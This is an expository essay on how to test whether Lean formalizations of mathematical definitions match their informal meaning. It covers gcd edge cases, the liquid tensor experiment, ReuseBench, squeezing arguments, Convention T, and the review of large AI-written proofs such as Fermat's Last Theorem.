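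A prover can also search for objects that satisfy a definition but shouldn't. Lean can't determine which objects a definition should exclude, so someone has to specify what would be suspicious. For the loose definition of "eigenvector" in AutoformBot's combinatorics library, one could have the prover try to prove that the zero vector is an eigenvector of every matrix. It would find a proof at once, making it obvious that the definition is missing the word "nonzero".

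Some suspicious patterns are common enough to look for automatically. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a set of checkers that work in two steps:

1. A checker finds a risky expression, such as a division or a subtraction of natural numbers.
2. It tries to prove the condition that makes the expression safe, such as a nonzero divisor, and reports the expression only if it fails.

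For example, given the earlier definition of a draw as m − n = 0, a checker would look for a proof that n ≤ m, find none and report the subtraction. Three other checkers look for specifications that are provably wrong or vacuously true. All of them take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they raise false alarms because they miss safety conditions stored in places such as the definition of a structure. They also cannot determine whether a definition with no risky expressions captures what its author meant.

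### Two definitions of the greatest common divisor

Even a long list of tests can miss the one place where two definitions differ. The greatest common divisor of two natural numbers a and b has two common definitions. Both require a number d that divides a and b. They differ in what makes d the "greatest":

- By size: every common divisor of a and b is at most d.
- By divisibility: every common divisor of a and b divides d.

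In Lean, where `∣` means "divides" and `∀ c` means "for every c", the difference is a single symbol at the end:

```lean
def GcdBySize (a b d : ℕ) : Prop :=
  d ∣ a ∧ d ∣ b ∧ ∀ c, c ∣ a → c ∣ b → c ≤ d

def GcdByDivisibility (a b d : ℕ) : Prop :=
  d ∣ a ∧ d ∣ b ∧ ∀ c, c ∣ a → c ∣ b → c ∣ d
```

| a and b | Common divisors | By size | By divisibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 18 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 6 | 6 |
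| 0 and 5 | 1, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | Every natural number | None | 0 |

Every natural number c divides 0, because 0 = c × 0. So the common divisors of 0 and 5 are the divisors of 5. Every natural number is a common divisor of 0 and 0, so there is no largest one. But 0 is also a common divisor, and every other number divides it, so 0 is the greatest by divisibility.

The definitions agree on every other pair. Suppose a and b are not both 0, and let g be their greatest common divisor by divisibility, which Euclid's algorithm finds. Then g is positive, because 0 divides only itself. Every common divisor divides g, so none is larger than g. So g is also the largest common divisor.

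Among the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, the definitions therefore differ on exactly one. A tester who picked 100 of these pairs at random would have a 1% chance of including it, and a tester who used only positive numbers would never find it. Experienced programmers would try 0 and 0 early, because errors often occur at such extremes, but an error can also be somewhere less obvious. For example, the definition "n is prime or n = 1,000,001" gives the right answer for every number up to a million but the wrong one for 1,000,001, which is 101 × 9,901.

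General properties work better as tests here too. "Every pair of numbers has a greatest common divisor" is a theorem for the definition by divisibility but false for the definition by size, and a prover could refute it with just the pair 0 and 0. Multiplying both numbers by k also multiplies their greatest common divisor by k under the definition by divisibility, but this fails under the definition by size when k is 0.

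A failed property shows that the definitions differ, but not which of them the author intended. Mathematicians usually set the greatest common divisor of 0 and 0 to 0 so that laws like the one about k hold without exceptions, but some authors leave it undefined.

Default values can also hide the difference. Suppose an author writes the definition by size as a function, so that the greatest common divisor is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the set of common divisors. Mathlib sets the supremum of an unbounded set of natural numbers to 0, so the function returns 0 for 0 and 0. It agrees with the definition by divisibility everywhere, but only because the default happens to be 0.

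### How the liquid tensor experiment tested its definitions

The best-documented use of such tests on advanced mathematics is in the liquid tensor experiment, a project completed in July 2022 that formalized a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean. The theorem states that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are zero for every i ≥ 1. If the project had defined Ext to always be zero, the theorem would have been trivial. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* recounts that the contributors joked about having done this by accident, then asked how anyone could be sure they had not.

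One of their answers was a standard first exercise on the subject. They proved in Lean that, for n ≠ 0,

Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n,

where ℤ/n is the group of remainders modulo n and ≅ means that two groups have the same structure. Roughly, Ext¹(A, B) lists the ways to combine A and B into a larger commutative group. When A and B are both ℤ/2, there are two ways, which give ℤ/4 and ℤ/2 × ℤ/2, and ℤ/2 does have two elements. If Ext were always zero, there would be only one way.

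This exercise uses ordinary commutative groups, while the theorem is about condensed ones, a variant designed to combine algebra with topology. Both rely on the same general definition of Ext, so the exercise rules out the joke. But it would not reveal a mistake in the definition of a condensed group. If that definition accidentally made every condensed group trivial, the theorem would again be true for an uninteresting reason. The contributors therefore tested the other definitions separately. For *p-Banach spaces*, the spaces of vectors in the theorem, they proved the expected rules about length and constructed a standard example from infinite sequences of real numbers.

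Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe this as inference to the best explanation. They compare it to the saying that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. The theorem depends on several thousand definitions, far more than most readers would check, but the tests are short and concern facts that specialists already know. Commelin and Topaz, who led the project, accept that no amount of such evidence is a proof.

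They also think a subtle mistake in a definition rarely makes a theorem trivially true, because an honest mathematician writes the formal proof with the real objects in mind. This argument is weaker for AI agents. In Gloeckle and colleagues' formalization of a combinatorics textbook, agents kept proving whatever lemmas they could from a broken definition of the Bender–Knuth involutions.

Writing the tests before the definition can help. Contributors to the liquid tensor experiment often wrote down the expected properties of an object before anyone had defined it, with `sorry` in place of both the definition and the proofs. For Ext, one such property could be that Ext⁰(A, B) is the group of structure-preserving maps from A to B. An author who starts this way cannot choose the tests to suit the finished definition. The properties also remain in place if the definition changes. When the project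 later extended Ext to more general objects, Lean identified every proof that no longer worked.

### Characterization theorems

A short list of properties is enough to identify some objects. A *characterization theorem* states that any two objects with the listed properties are isomorphic, meaning their elements match one to one in a way that preserves all the relevant structure. Proving that a formal object has these properties shows that it is essentially the right one, even if its construction looks strange.

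The standard example is the real numbers. An *ordered field* is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and an order that obey the rules of school algebra. It is *complete* if every nonempty set of its elements with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The fractions form an ordered field that is not complete, because the set of fractions whose square is less than 2 has no least upper bound that is itself a fraction. *Elementary Real Analysis* (2025) gives the theorem that the real numbers are a complete ordered field and that any two complete ordered fields are isomorphic.

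To see why, take any complete ordered field F and match its 0 and 1 with the real numbers 0 and 1. Addition and division then determine the match for every fraction. A real number x that isn't a fraction is matched with the least upper bound in F of the fractions below x, which exists because F is complete. Every element of F is matched, because completeness also rules out infinitely large elements and nonzero elements infinitely close to 0.

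Mathlib builds the real numbers out of sequences of fractions. The liquid tensor experiment proved that the result is a complete ordered field and that any other complete ordered field is isomorphic to it in exactly one way. This settles far more than a list of examples could, because isomorphic systems satisfy the same statements about addition, multiplication and order.

The choice of properties matters more than their number. *Real Analysis in Reverse* (Propp, 2012) examines 18 familiar facts about the real numbers and shows that eleven of them, including completeness, are true in no other ordered field. The other seven are also true in some other ordered field. One of the eleven is the intermediate value property, that a continuous function going from negative to positive must be 0 somewhere in between.

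The *formal Laurent series* are a different ordered field. They contain a positive element ε that is smaller than 1/n for every natural number n, which no real number is. Yet the following facts about the real numbers are also true of them:

- If the terms of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another (a Cauchy sequence), the sequence converges.
- An alternating sum converges if its terms shrink steadily to 0.
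- A sum converges if the sum of the absolute values of its terms does.
- Closed intervals nested inside one another, with lengths that shrink to 0, have a point in common.

A tester who proved all four facts about a formal number system might well conclude that it was the real numbers, but that conclusion could be wrong. Testing for the intermediate value property would have been enough to rule out the Laurent series.

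The word "complete" causes the same problem. Propp warns that some authors use it to mean only that every Cauchy sequence converges. With that meaning, the Laurent series are also a complete ordered field, and the characterization theorem is false. Adding the Archimedean property, that every element is smaller than some natural number, makes the theorem true again. A reader of a formal characterization therefore has to check what "complete" means in the code.

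A person must also accept that the listed properties describe the intended notion, because Lean can prove only that they determine the object. Mathematicians settled this long ago for the real numbers, though one who wanted a number line with infinitely small distances would reject the Archimedean property and, with it, the real numbers. The approach also works only for notions that pick out a single object. The definition of "group" is meant to cover groups that are not isomorphic, so it cannot be tested by proving that all its instances are isomorphic.

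### Agreement with a second definition

A proof that two separately written definitions are equivalent is good evidence for both, because they could only be wrong if the same mistake occurred in each. The liquid tensor experiment used this test for its spaces of measures. It defined them by a construction that starts from finite sets, then proved that they match a more familiar description in terms of functions on continuous functions.

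*PCF All the Way Down* (Dupuy, Levy and colleagues, 2026) is a recent case in which AI systems helped write the Lean code. The paper is about "post-critically finite" maps. A polynomial in one variable is post-critically finite if applying it repeatedly takes each critical point, where the derivative is 0, through only finitely many values. For example, x² − 1 is post-critically finite because 0 goes to −1 and back to 0, but x² + 1 is not, because 0 goes to 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on.

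In higher dimensions, mathematicians look at where the map branches, which can be defined in more than one way. The definitions agree on smooth spaces but can differ on spaces that cross or touch themselves. Dupuy and colleagues prove their main theorem for one definition and give an example in which it fails for two others, so the theorem would be false in a formalization that used either of those two. They report a Lean proof that the condition in their code is equivalent to the paper's definition, and Lean proofs of every worked example.

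Lean can compare only formal definitions, so the paper's definition also had to be written in Lean first. A reader still has to check that version against the printed text, which is easier if the Lean follows the paper's wording. An equivalence can also be vacuous, as in CLEVER, which is a good reason to prove the examples too. If the same person or model wrote both formal definitions, they may contain the same misunderstanding.

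Projects that draw on many sources often need such proofs anyway. *FormaTheoria* notes that books and papers may define the same object in different ways, or use one name for different objects. Even if agents translate each source faithfully, they may still be unable to combine the results until someone proves the definitions equivalent. If the definitions are not equivalent, attempting the proof reveals that the sources define different objects.

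### ReuseBench: whether later statements can use a definition

All these tests require someone to choose the facts to prove. Pan and colleagues took these facts from the later parts of a theory. Their benchmark, ReuseBench, covers eight theories, mostly from introductory textbooks, on subjects such as random walks, error-correcting codes and how much selfish behavior worsens outcomes in games. It contains 102 definitions and 410 later statements. The statements form five layers, from basic properties through textbook exercises, intermediate lemmas and core results to theorems from research papers.

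Five AI models each formalized the definitions of every theory twice. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the later statements in Lean on top of each set of definitions, one layer at a time, without proving them. It had to declare every workaround, such as revising a definition, wrapping it in another or stating a theorem unfaithfully. A set of definitions counts as fully compatible only if no statement in any layer needed a workaround. The researchers checked 20 of the reported problems by hand, and all were genuine.

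The models worked either from the textbook's own wording or from a cleaned version. The cleaned version states hidden assumptions, covers missing edge cases and removes claims that belong in theorems. The table gives the share of fully compatible sets, with 16 sets behind each model's figure:

| Model | Textbook wording | Cleaned wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 87.5% |
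| GPT-6 Astra | 43.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 43.8% |
| Average | 40% | 77.5% |

The standard is strict because a theory has about 51 later statements on average, and a single workaround makes the whole set fail. With textbook wording, 6.4% of the basic properties needed a workaround, compared with 11% to 15% of the statements in the other layers. A definition can therefore seem fine at first and cause trouble only after a lot of work depends on it.

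The gain from cleaned wording suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out what a textbook means, and less of it in writing Lean. But Pan and colleagues consulted the later layers to decide which edge cases and assumptions to spell out. Someone formalizing a new theory doesn't have that hindsight, so their improvement would probably be smaller.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a model judge could detect bad definitions early. Of the 80 sets they used, 50 were fully compatible, so a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy of 0.625. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 0.65 when given just the definitions and their informal wording, but 0.85 when also given the first layer, the basic properties written in Lean. Further layers did not help. Formalizing the definitions cost $4.32 per set on average, while stating the basic properties and running the judge five times cost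 $0.48, about 11% as much.

By majority vote over five runs, the judge given only the definitions rejected 21 of the 30 bad sets, but also 18 of the 50 good ones. With the basic properties, it rejected 22 (73%) of the bad sets, so almost all of the improvement in accuracy must have come from rejecting fewer good sets. The test was also easier than a real prediction, because a workaround in the first layer is enough to make a set incompatible, and the judge was given that layer.

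In the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the definitions, stated all the later theorems, reported its own workarounds and judged the results. A stronger model might not have needed some of those workarounds. The manual check covered only problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had reported, so nobody knows how many others the model missed.

ReuseBench measures reusability, not faithfulness, so an unfaithful definition can pass, especially since the later statements need no proofs. A model could write "every number greater than 1 has an `IsPrime` divisor" without any workaround, and only an attempt to prove it would show it is false.

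## Whether faithfulness can itself be proved

Lean can check a proof that `IsPrime` and Mathlib's `Nat.Prime` differ, because both are formal definitions. The result is useful only to someone who already trusts `Nat.Prime`. An author could justify that trust by proving `Nat.Prime` equivalent to a third definition, "has exactly two divisors", but then someone has to trust the third. However long the chain gets, each proof connects one formal definition to another, not to the informal idea of a prime number that people had before anyone wrote it in Lean. Translating the code back into English does not solve the problem either, because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone then has to show that the English means the same as the code.

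The logician Georg Kreisel accepted this limit but looked for a way to reason rigorously about informal notions. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa 2021) reconstructs his method from his papers of the 1960s. For Kreisel, formal rigour means setting out rules and checking that a derivation follows them, and it does not apply to the choice of notions. *Informal rigour* starts from properties that an informal notion evidently has and draws conclusions from them mathematically. Kreisel likened the result to a "philosophical proof".

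Some things can be proved about informal notions. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) gives an example from the theory of computation. A function is *primitive recursive* if a program can compute it using only loops that repeat a number of times known in advance. Suppose f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on is a list of all these functions, produced by going through the programs one by one. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone could compute g(n) by finding the program for fₙ, running it on n and adding 1. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. Textbooks call it a theorem that some computable functions are not primitive recursive, even though "computable" here is an informal notion.

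### Kreisel's squeezing argument

A squeezing argument traps an informal notion between two exact ones and then proves that the exact ones coincide. Trapping a notion is easy, but it does not make the notion precise without that proof. In Smith's example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet. "Tall" remains as vague as before because many men are between five and seven feet.

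Kreisel's example is the notion of a valid argument in first-order logic. Informally, an argument is valid because of its form if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever things exist and whatever its names and predicates stand for. "All dogs bark; Fido is a dog; so Fido barks" is valid in this sense, but it would not be if "all" were changed to "some".

A *model* is the exact counterpart of "whatever things there are". It consists of a set of objects and a choice of what each name and predicate stands for in that set. A *countermodel* is a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the second argument about Fido, let the objects be the natural numbers, let "dog" mean "even" and "barks" mean "greater than 10", and let Fido be 4. Some even numbers are greater than 10, and 4 is even, but 4 is not greater than 10.

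The squeezing argument has three steps:

| Step | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If an argument has a proof in first-order logic, it is informally valid. | The judgment that each rule of the logic preserves truth, whatever the words stand for |
| 2 | If an argument is informally valid, it has no countermodel. | The judgment that every model is one of the situations the informal notion covers |
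| 3 | If an argument has no countermodel, it has a proof. | Gödel's completeness theorem |

The steps form a circle, so an argument has a proof exactly when it is informally valid, and exactly when it has no countermodel. A proof assistant can check step 3, since it mentions only exact notions. It can also check part of step 1, that if each rule preserves truth, so does any proof built from the rules. It cannot check that the rules match the informal notion, or that step 2 is right.

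These judgments can fail. In the first version of LCS-Bench's logic, the rule for "for all" lacked its side conditions, so anyone running the squeezing argument for that version would have to reject step 1. The argument therefore makes faithfulness depend on several small claims about rules, which are easier to judge than one large claim about validity.

Smith makes step 2 safer by considering only countermodels in the natural numbers, like the one for Fido. Hardly anyone would call an argument valid if it fails for ordinary numbers, though people may disagree about which enormous sets exist. The completeness theorem allows this restriction because it shows that any argument with no countermodel in the natural numbers has a proof. Dean and Kurokawa note that Kreisel found the same reasoning in Gödel's original work, which predates the modern definition of a model.

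The conclusion needs proof because a model is a set, and some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. An argument might in principle hold in every model and still fail in one of these larger structures. Steps 1 and 3 rule this out, because an argument that holds in every model has a proof, and a proof preserves truth in structures of any size. In second-order logic, "for all" can also range over every property of the objects, and the same reasoning doesn't work because no system of rules proves all the valid arguments.

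### Which informal notion the argument captures

Some philosophers, including Hartry Field, take Kreisel's argument to show that the intuitive notion of validity coincides with the exact one. Smith thinks there is no single intuitive notion. For example, people disagree about whether a contradiction implies every statement, even unrelated ones. They may also hesitate to call "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" valid, because although it can't lead from truth to falsehood, it relies on chemistry.

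Smith therefore distinguishes three levels:

- a jumble of ideas about what follows from what;
- the notion of validity in virtue of form, still informal but sharp enough to settle the cases of the contradiction and the water;
- the exact notions of a proof and a countermodel.

The squeezing argument connects only the second level with the third. Moving from the first level to the second means favoring some ideas over others, and people could reasonably have favored different ones. Carnap's informal clarification, which comes before an explication, is a similar step.

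Kreisel seems to have thought less sharpening was necessary. On Dean and Kurokawa's reading, he meant the notion of validity that mathematicians had used since at least the mid-nineteenth century, and he denied that it was vague before anyone related it to the exact notions. This is plausible for classical mathematics, where practitioners largely agreed on which arguments were valid, but less so for validity in general.

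Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, press the objection further and argue that such arguments fail to single out one informal notion of validity. Dean and Kurokawa quote a remark by Stephen Read that helps show why. Anyone who believes in the rules of some logic, and has a completeness theorem for it, can run the same argument for that logic. An intuitionist, who does not accept that "P or not P" holds for every statement P, could run it with different rules and a different account of what makes a statement true. The classical logician and the intuitionist would then reach exact definitions that disagree, and the squeezing argument does not determine which of them has the right notion of validity.

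Within each approach, anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 of the argument must still accept that the exact definition covers the right arguments, even if they haven't decided in advance how large a structure can be.

### Extending the argument to computability

The informal notion in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith, 2010) is a function that someone can compute by an algorithm. Church's Thesis is the claim that these are exactly the *recursive* functions, which are also the functions that a Turing machine can compute. (A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.) Mathematicians usually support the thesis by pointing out that no one has found a counterexample and that different ways of making the notion exact have all led to the same functions.

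The lower bound is easy. If a function is recursive, a Turing machine program computes it, and a person with enough time and paper could follow that program.

The upper bound has to be generous enough to cover anything that deserves to be called an algorithm. Turing's own analysis assumed a tape with a fixed layout, which Smith considers too restrictive, because people computing by hand add pages and throw others away. Smith instead uses conditions that Kolmogorov and Uspenskii worked out in the 1950s:

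- The algorithm uses finitely many basic symbols.
- It stores them in cells connected by pointers, with a limit on the number of pointers leaving each cell.
- Each step changes only a patch of limited size. It can rearrange the patch and add a limited number of new cells.
- The next step takes place within a limited distance of the last one.
- The algorithm consists of finitely many instructions, each of finite length.

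The limits can be arbitrarily large, provided they stay fixed throughout the computation. A single step could rewrite a patch the size of a galaxy, though no one would call that simple. This is acceptable because an upper bound can include too much as long as it leaves nothing out. Smith argues that this one leaves nothing out, because a procedure that broke one of the conditions would need someone whose abilities grew without limit during the computation.

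The last step is to prove that every function computable under these conditions is recursive. The proof gives each state of the cells a code number and shows that a recursive function can calculate each code number from the one before. The two bounds therefore coincide, and the informal notion, which lies between them, must coincide with both.

Here too the informal notion has already been sharpened somewhat. Before that, "can be computed" might mean by a person or by a machine, in practice or in principle, and under the actual laws of physics or others. Smith thinks there is no way to decide among these meanings for the unsharpened notion, and claims only that the notion of an *algorithm* is definite enough.

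Smith calls the result a proof of Church's Thesis, while acknowledging that this is a minority view. Chow (2016) rejects that description of squeezing arguments in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. For Chow, the mathematical part concerns only exact sets that lie between two exact bounds. Someone must still affirm that the informal concept lies between them, which is not mathematics. Smith would reply that mathematicians already accept proofs with informal steps, such as the one about g. The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". On either view, Lean could check the theorem that the bounds coincide, but not that the informal concept lies between them.

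Most notions have no such pair of bounds, and even for a simple mathematical notion, the bounds can differ. The two definitions of the greatest common divisor, by size and by divisibility, could serve as the lower and upper bounds, but they differ for 0 and 0. No theorem can resolve that difference, so someone has to choose a definition.

### Tarski's test for a definition of truth

Tarski's demand that a definition of truth be materially adequate seems to lead straight into the regress. To prove that a formal definition picks out exactly the true sentences, one apparently needs another formal definition of "true sentence" to compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Tarski avoided this. Instead of one comparison between two definitions of truth, Tarski required a separate equivalence for every sentence of the language. One instance is:

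The sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

In an equivalence of the form "X is true if and only if p", p is a sentence and X is its name. The left side applies the word "true" to the named sentence. The right side is the sentence itself, without the word "true", so it needs no second definition of truth. Tarski called a definition of truth adequate if all equivalences of this form follow from it, a test known as *Convention T*.

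Suppose a language has only two sentences, "snow is white" and "grass is red". One could define truth for it as follows:

x is true if and only if either x is "snow is white" and snow is white, or x is "grass is red" and grass is red.

If x is "snow is white", the second alternative drops out because x is a different sentence, and what remains is the instance above. The other instance follows in the same way. Most languages have infinitely many sentences, so Tarski could not list them. His definitions build up from the parts of a sentence, for example by making "F and G" true exactly when F and G are both true. (To handle "for all", he first had to define what it is for objects to satisfy an incomplete sentence such as "x is white".)

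A definition could satisfy all the equivalences and still count the Moon as true, because the Moon is not a sentence and no equivalence mentions it. Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski’s Convention T*, draw attention to a second condition that prevents this by requiring it to be provable that everything true is a sentence.

A proof assistant could check that a definition meets both conditions for a suitable formal language, but choosing Convention T as the test is still a judgment about the informal notion of truth. Someone with a different conception of truth could accept every proof and still reject the test. Tarski recognized that people use "true" in several ways and chose to follow Aristotle's conception, on which a statement is true if it describes things as they are.

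The method also requires a stronger language than the one whose truth it defines. If a language could define its own truth, it could contain a sentence meaning "This sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Set theory, which mathematicians commonly use as the standard for all of mathematics, therefore cannot contain a full definition of its own truth. According to the encyclopedia, the usual solution is to give that definition informally in English.

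Few concepts have a test like Convention T. It works for truth because any sentence states the condition for its own truth, so one pattern gives the right answer for every case. No similar pattern works for "prime". Completing "7 is prime if and only if …" requires an account of what primes are, and the faithfulness of that account is what needs to be tested. A characterization theorem, like the one for the real numbers, comes closest to such a test, but someone must first accept its list of properties. The concepts that do resemble truth in this way are also about language. Tarski mentions designation, for which one can write "The name 'Paris' designates Paris".

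### A "least n" that may not exist

Squeezing arguments and Convention T give positive results for a few well-chosen notions. Bastounis and colleagues prove a negative result about translating mathematical text in general. Their result concerns definitions that implicitly assume something exists.

In their example, a textbook lists infinitely many polynomial equations, each in an unknown n and several other unknowns. The textbook's author picks one and defines n as the least natural number for which it has no solution in the other unknowns. The author then defines r = 1 / (n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark looks trivial because the identity holds for every number, but if the equation has a solution for every n, no such least n exists and r is undefined.

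Bastounis and colleagues take x + y = n as a simple case. It always has a solution, with x = n and y = 0. A shortened version of their Lean code is:

```lean
noncomputable def leastN : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (leastN + 1)

theorem square_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

`noncomputable` marks a definition that Lean should not compile into a runnable program, and `ring` proves algebraic identities. `sInf` returns the least member of a set of natural numbers. Here the set is empty, so `sInf` returns its default value, 0. The code therefore sets r to 1, even though the text fails to define r, and Lean accepts the theorem, which now amounts to 4 = 4.

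In this case the mistake is easy to see, but whether a least n exists can depend on serious mathematics. The least natural number that is not a sum of two squares is 3, and the least that is not a sum of three squares is 7. Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is a sum of four squares, so there is no least number that is not. The three definitions look alike, and someone has to know Lagrange's theorem to recognize that the last one fails.

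Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can determine for every such equation whether the least n exists, once the equations may have nine or more other unknowns. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. The question about the least n is harder, because it would remain unsolvable even with an imaginary device that answered every halting question.

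Such a device could determine whether there is a solution for any single value of n. A program can search for solutions and stop if it finds one, so it is enough to ask the device whether that program stops. But determining whether *some* n has no solution may take infinitely many questions, one for each n. The proof that no shortcut exists uses the fact that, for any program, there is a polynomial equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. A least n without a solution then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input, and logicians already knew that the device could not determine this for every program.

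The result extends to more complicated definitions, with further layers of "for every" and "there exists". Bastounis and colleagues summarize it by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem". They measure a problem's difficulty by how many limits are needed to solve it. The halting problem takes one, since a program can answer "it never stops" and change that answer if the program being tested stops. The answer is eventually right, although no one may know when. The basic question about the least n takes two limits, and each further layer adds another. "Any computational problem" therefore means any problem that can be solved with some fixed number of limits.

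### What the theorem implies for ordinary texts

The theorem is about the worst case. It implies that any program that always answers will be wrong about some equations, but it gives no error rate. Most authors who write "the least n such that" have just proved that such an n exists or can prove it in a line. For example, there is a least prime above 100 because there are infinitely many primes. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer human translators to AI systems, unless people can solve problems that no computer can.

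The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues rules out a system that always returns either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none is possible. It does not rule out a system that can give up, and they accept that a trustworthy system must sometimes admit that it does not know. For example, an AI system could use Mathlib's `Nat.find`, which, unlike `sInf`, returns the least number with a given property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists. The system would produce a sound definition whenever it found a proof, and could otherwise report that it had not found one.

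The difficulty may also not lie in translation. A person can translate "the largest prime is odd" into French without knowing whether there is a largest prime. Similarly, a Lean file could state the existence of the least n as a separate lemma, for someone to prove or refute. Bastounis and colleagues hold that no faithful translation exists if the text's definition fails. But if a faithful translation of a false claim can itself be false, then the hard problem is determining whether the text is correct, and matching the code to the text could still be easy.

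The example also supports a more practical warning that does not depend on the theorem. If a system revises its code until Lean accepts it, nothing in that process favors `Nat.find` over `sInf`. The `sInf` version compiles for every equation, including x + y = n, for which there is clearly no such n.

### The correspondence problem for proofs

Philosophers have met a similar difficulty with proofs. On what they call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if it indicates that a formal one exists. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, distinguish two readings of this view:

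- Thin: if an informal proof is correct, then there is some formal proof of the same theorem.
- Thick: if an informal proof is correct, then there is a formal proof of the theorem that corresponds to that particular informal proof.

On the thin reading, a formal proof confirms a theorem but not any particular informal argument for it. Suppose mathematicians trust a long, clumsy proof of a theorem and want to know whether a short, elegant one also works. A formal proof by just any route would only confirm the theorem, which they already know is true. They need the thick reading, which requires knowing what makes a formal proof correspond to an informal one.

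DeDeo and Duede require that the formal statement adequately *represent* the theorem and that the formal proof *track* the steps of the informal one. They illustrate tracking with a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. It supposes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the numbers up to N, and adds 1 to get M. It then concludes that M is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. That does not follow, since if N is 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct proof concludes only that M has a prime divisor, which must be larger than N. Lean accepts correct proofs of the theorem, but they do not vindicate the flawed one. Bastounis and colleagues report places where the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not track the written one.

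Definitions matter for representation. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. The formal proof tracked the informal one, but no number satisfied the formal definition of "prime", so the theorem was vacuous. This is a problem even on the thin reading, which assumes that the formal proof proves the *same theorem*. A definition has no steps to track, so for a definition on its own, correspondence depends only on representation.

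People who formalize mathematics make correspondence easier to judge by breaking proofs into many small statements. DeDeo and Duede count 17 labeled results in the written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and their sums. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations. A reader can usually put each declaration's statement into words, even if the automated steps in its proof are unintelligible. But the extra statements help only if someone reads them, and each one depends on definitions that may be unfaithful.

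DeDeo and Duede describe three kinds of evidence that an informal proof and its formal version correspond. Structural evidence comes from comparing the two texts, for instance by checking that both define M in the same way. Causal evidence is knowledge of how the formal version came about, such as knowing that a person wrote a certain line of Lean because of a certain step in the informal proof. Explanatory evidence arises when one version helps people understand the other, for example by filling a gap. Each kind can mislead, but they tend to fail for different reasons, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone, though it is still inductive rather than deductive.

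AI systems weaken two of the three. DeDeo and Duede find it unclear which aspects of the causal history matter when an AI tool has done the translating, and a formal proof that no one can follow explains little. Judging faithfulness then depends mostly on comparing the two texts, which becomes harder as new mathematics moves further from what the library's authors had in mind.

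## Who vouches for the definitions in large AI-produced proofs

In 2026 AI systems wrote several Lean proofs that run to millions of lines. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes, a proof that passes the kernel establishes its statement whether or not anyone reads the proof. Someone still has to read the statement and vouch for the definitions it uses. Depending on the theorem, this can take anywhere from a minute to weeks of work by a panel of experts.

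### Statements that use familiar definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem is among the easiest to vouch for. Anthropic's report on Claude's formalization counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, but the statement itself is short. One way to write it is:

```lean
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)
    (hz : 0 < z) (hn : 2 < n) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := sorry
```

The conditions `hx`, `hy` and `hz` require x, y and z to be positive, `hn` requires n to be greater than 2, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. The rest of the statement uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so a reader has to take very little on trust.

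Even this statement can be written incorrectly. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a version without the three positivity conditions, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no one can prove it, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that weakens the theorem is more dangerous. With `3 < n` in place of `2 < n`, the theorem would omit the case n = 3, and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

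Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the finished code. His own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided. Compiling the code checks the proof, but a careful reader still has to check the statement.

The Riemann Hypothesis requires slightly more trust. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Claude. As Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and extends to every complex number except 1. In Mathlib's version, every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib also excludes s = 1, where the function has only a default value.

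Few readers could judge Mathlib's construction of the zeta function directly, but they can rely on theorems proved about it. Mathlib includes proofs that the function equals the familiar sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so these theorems identify it, much as completeness identifies the real numbers among ordered fields.

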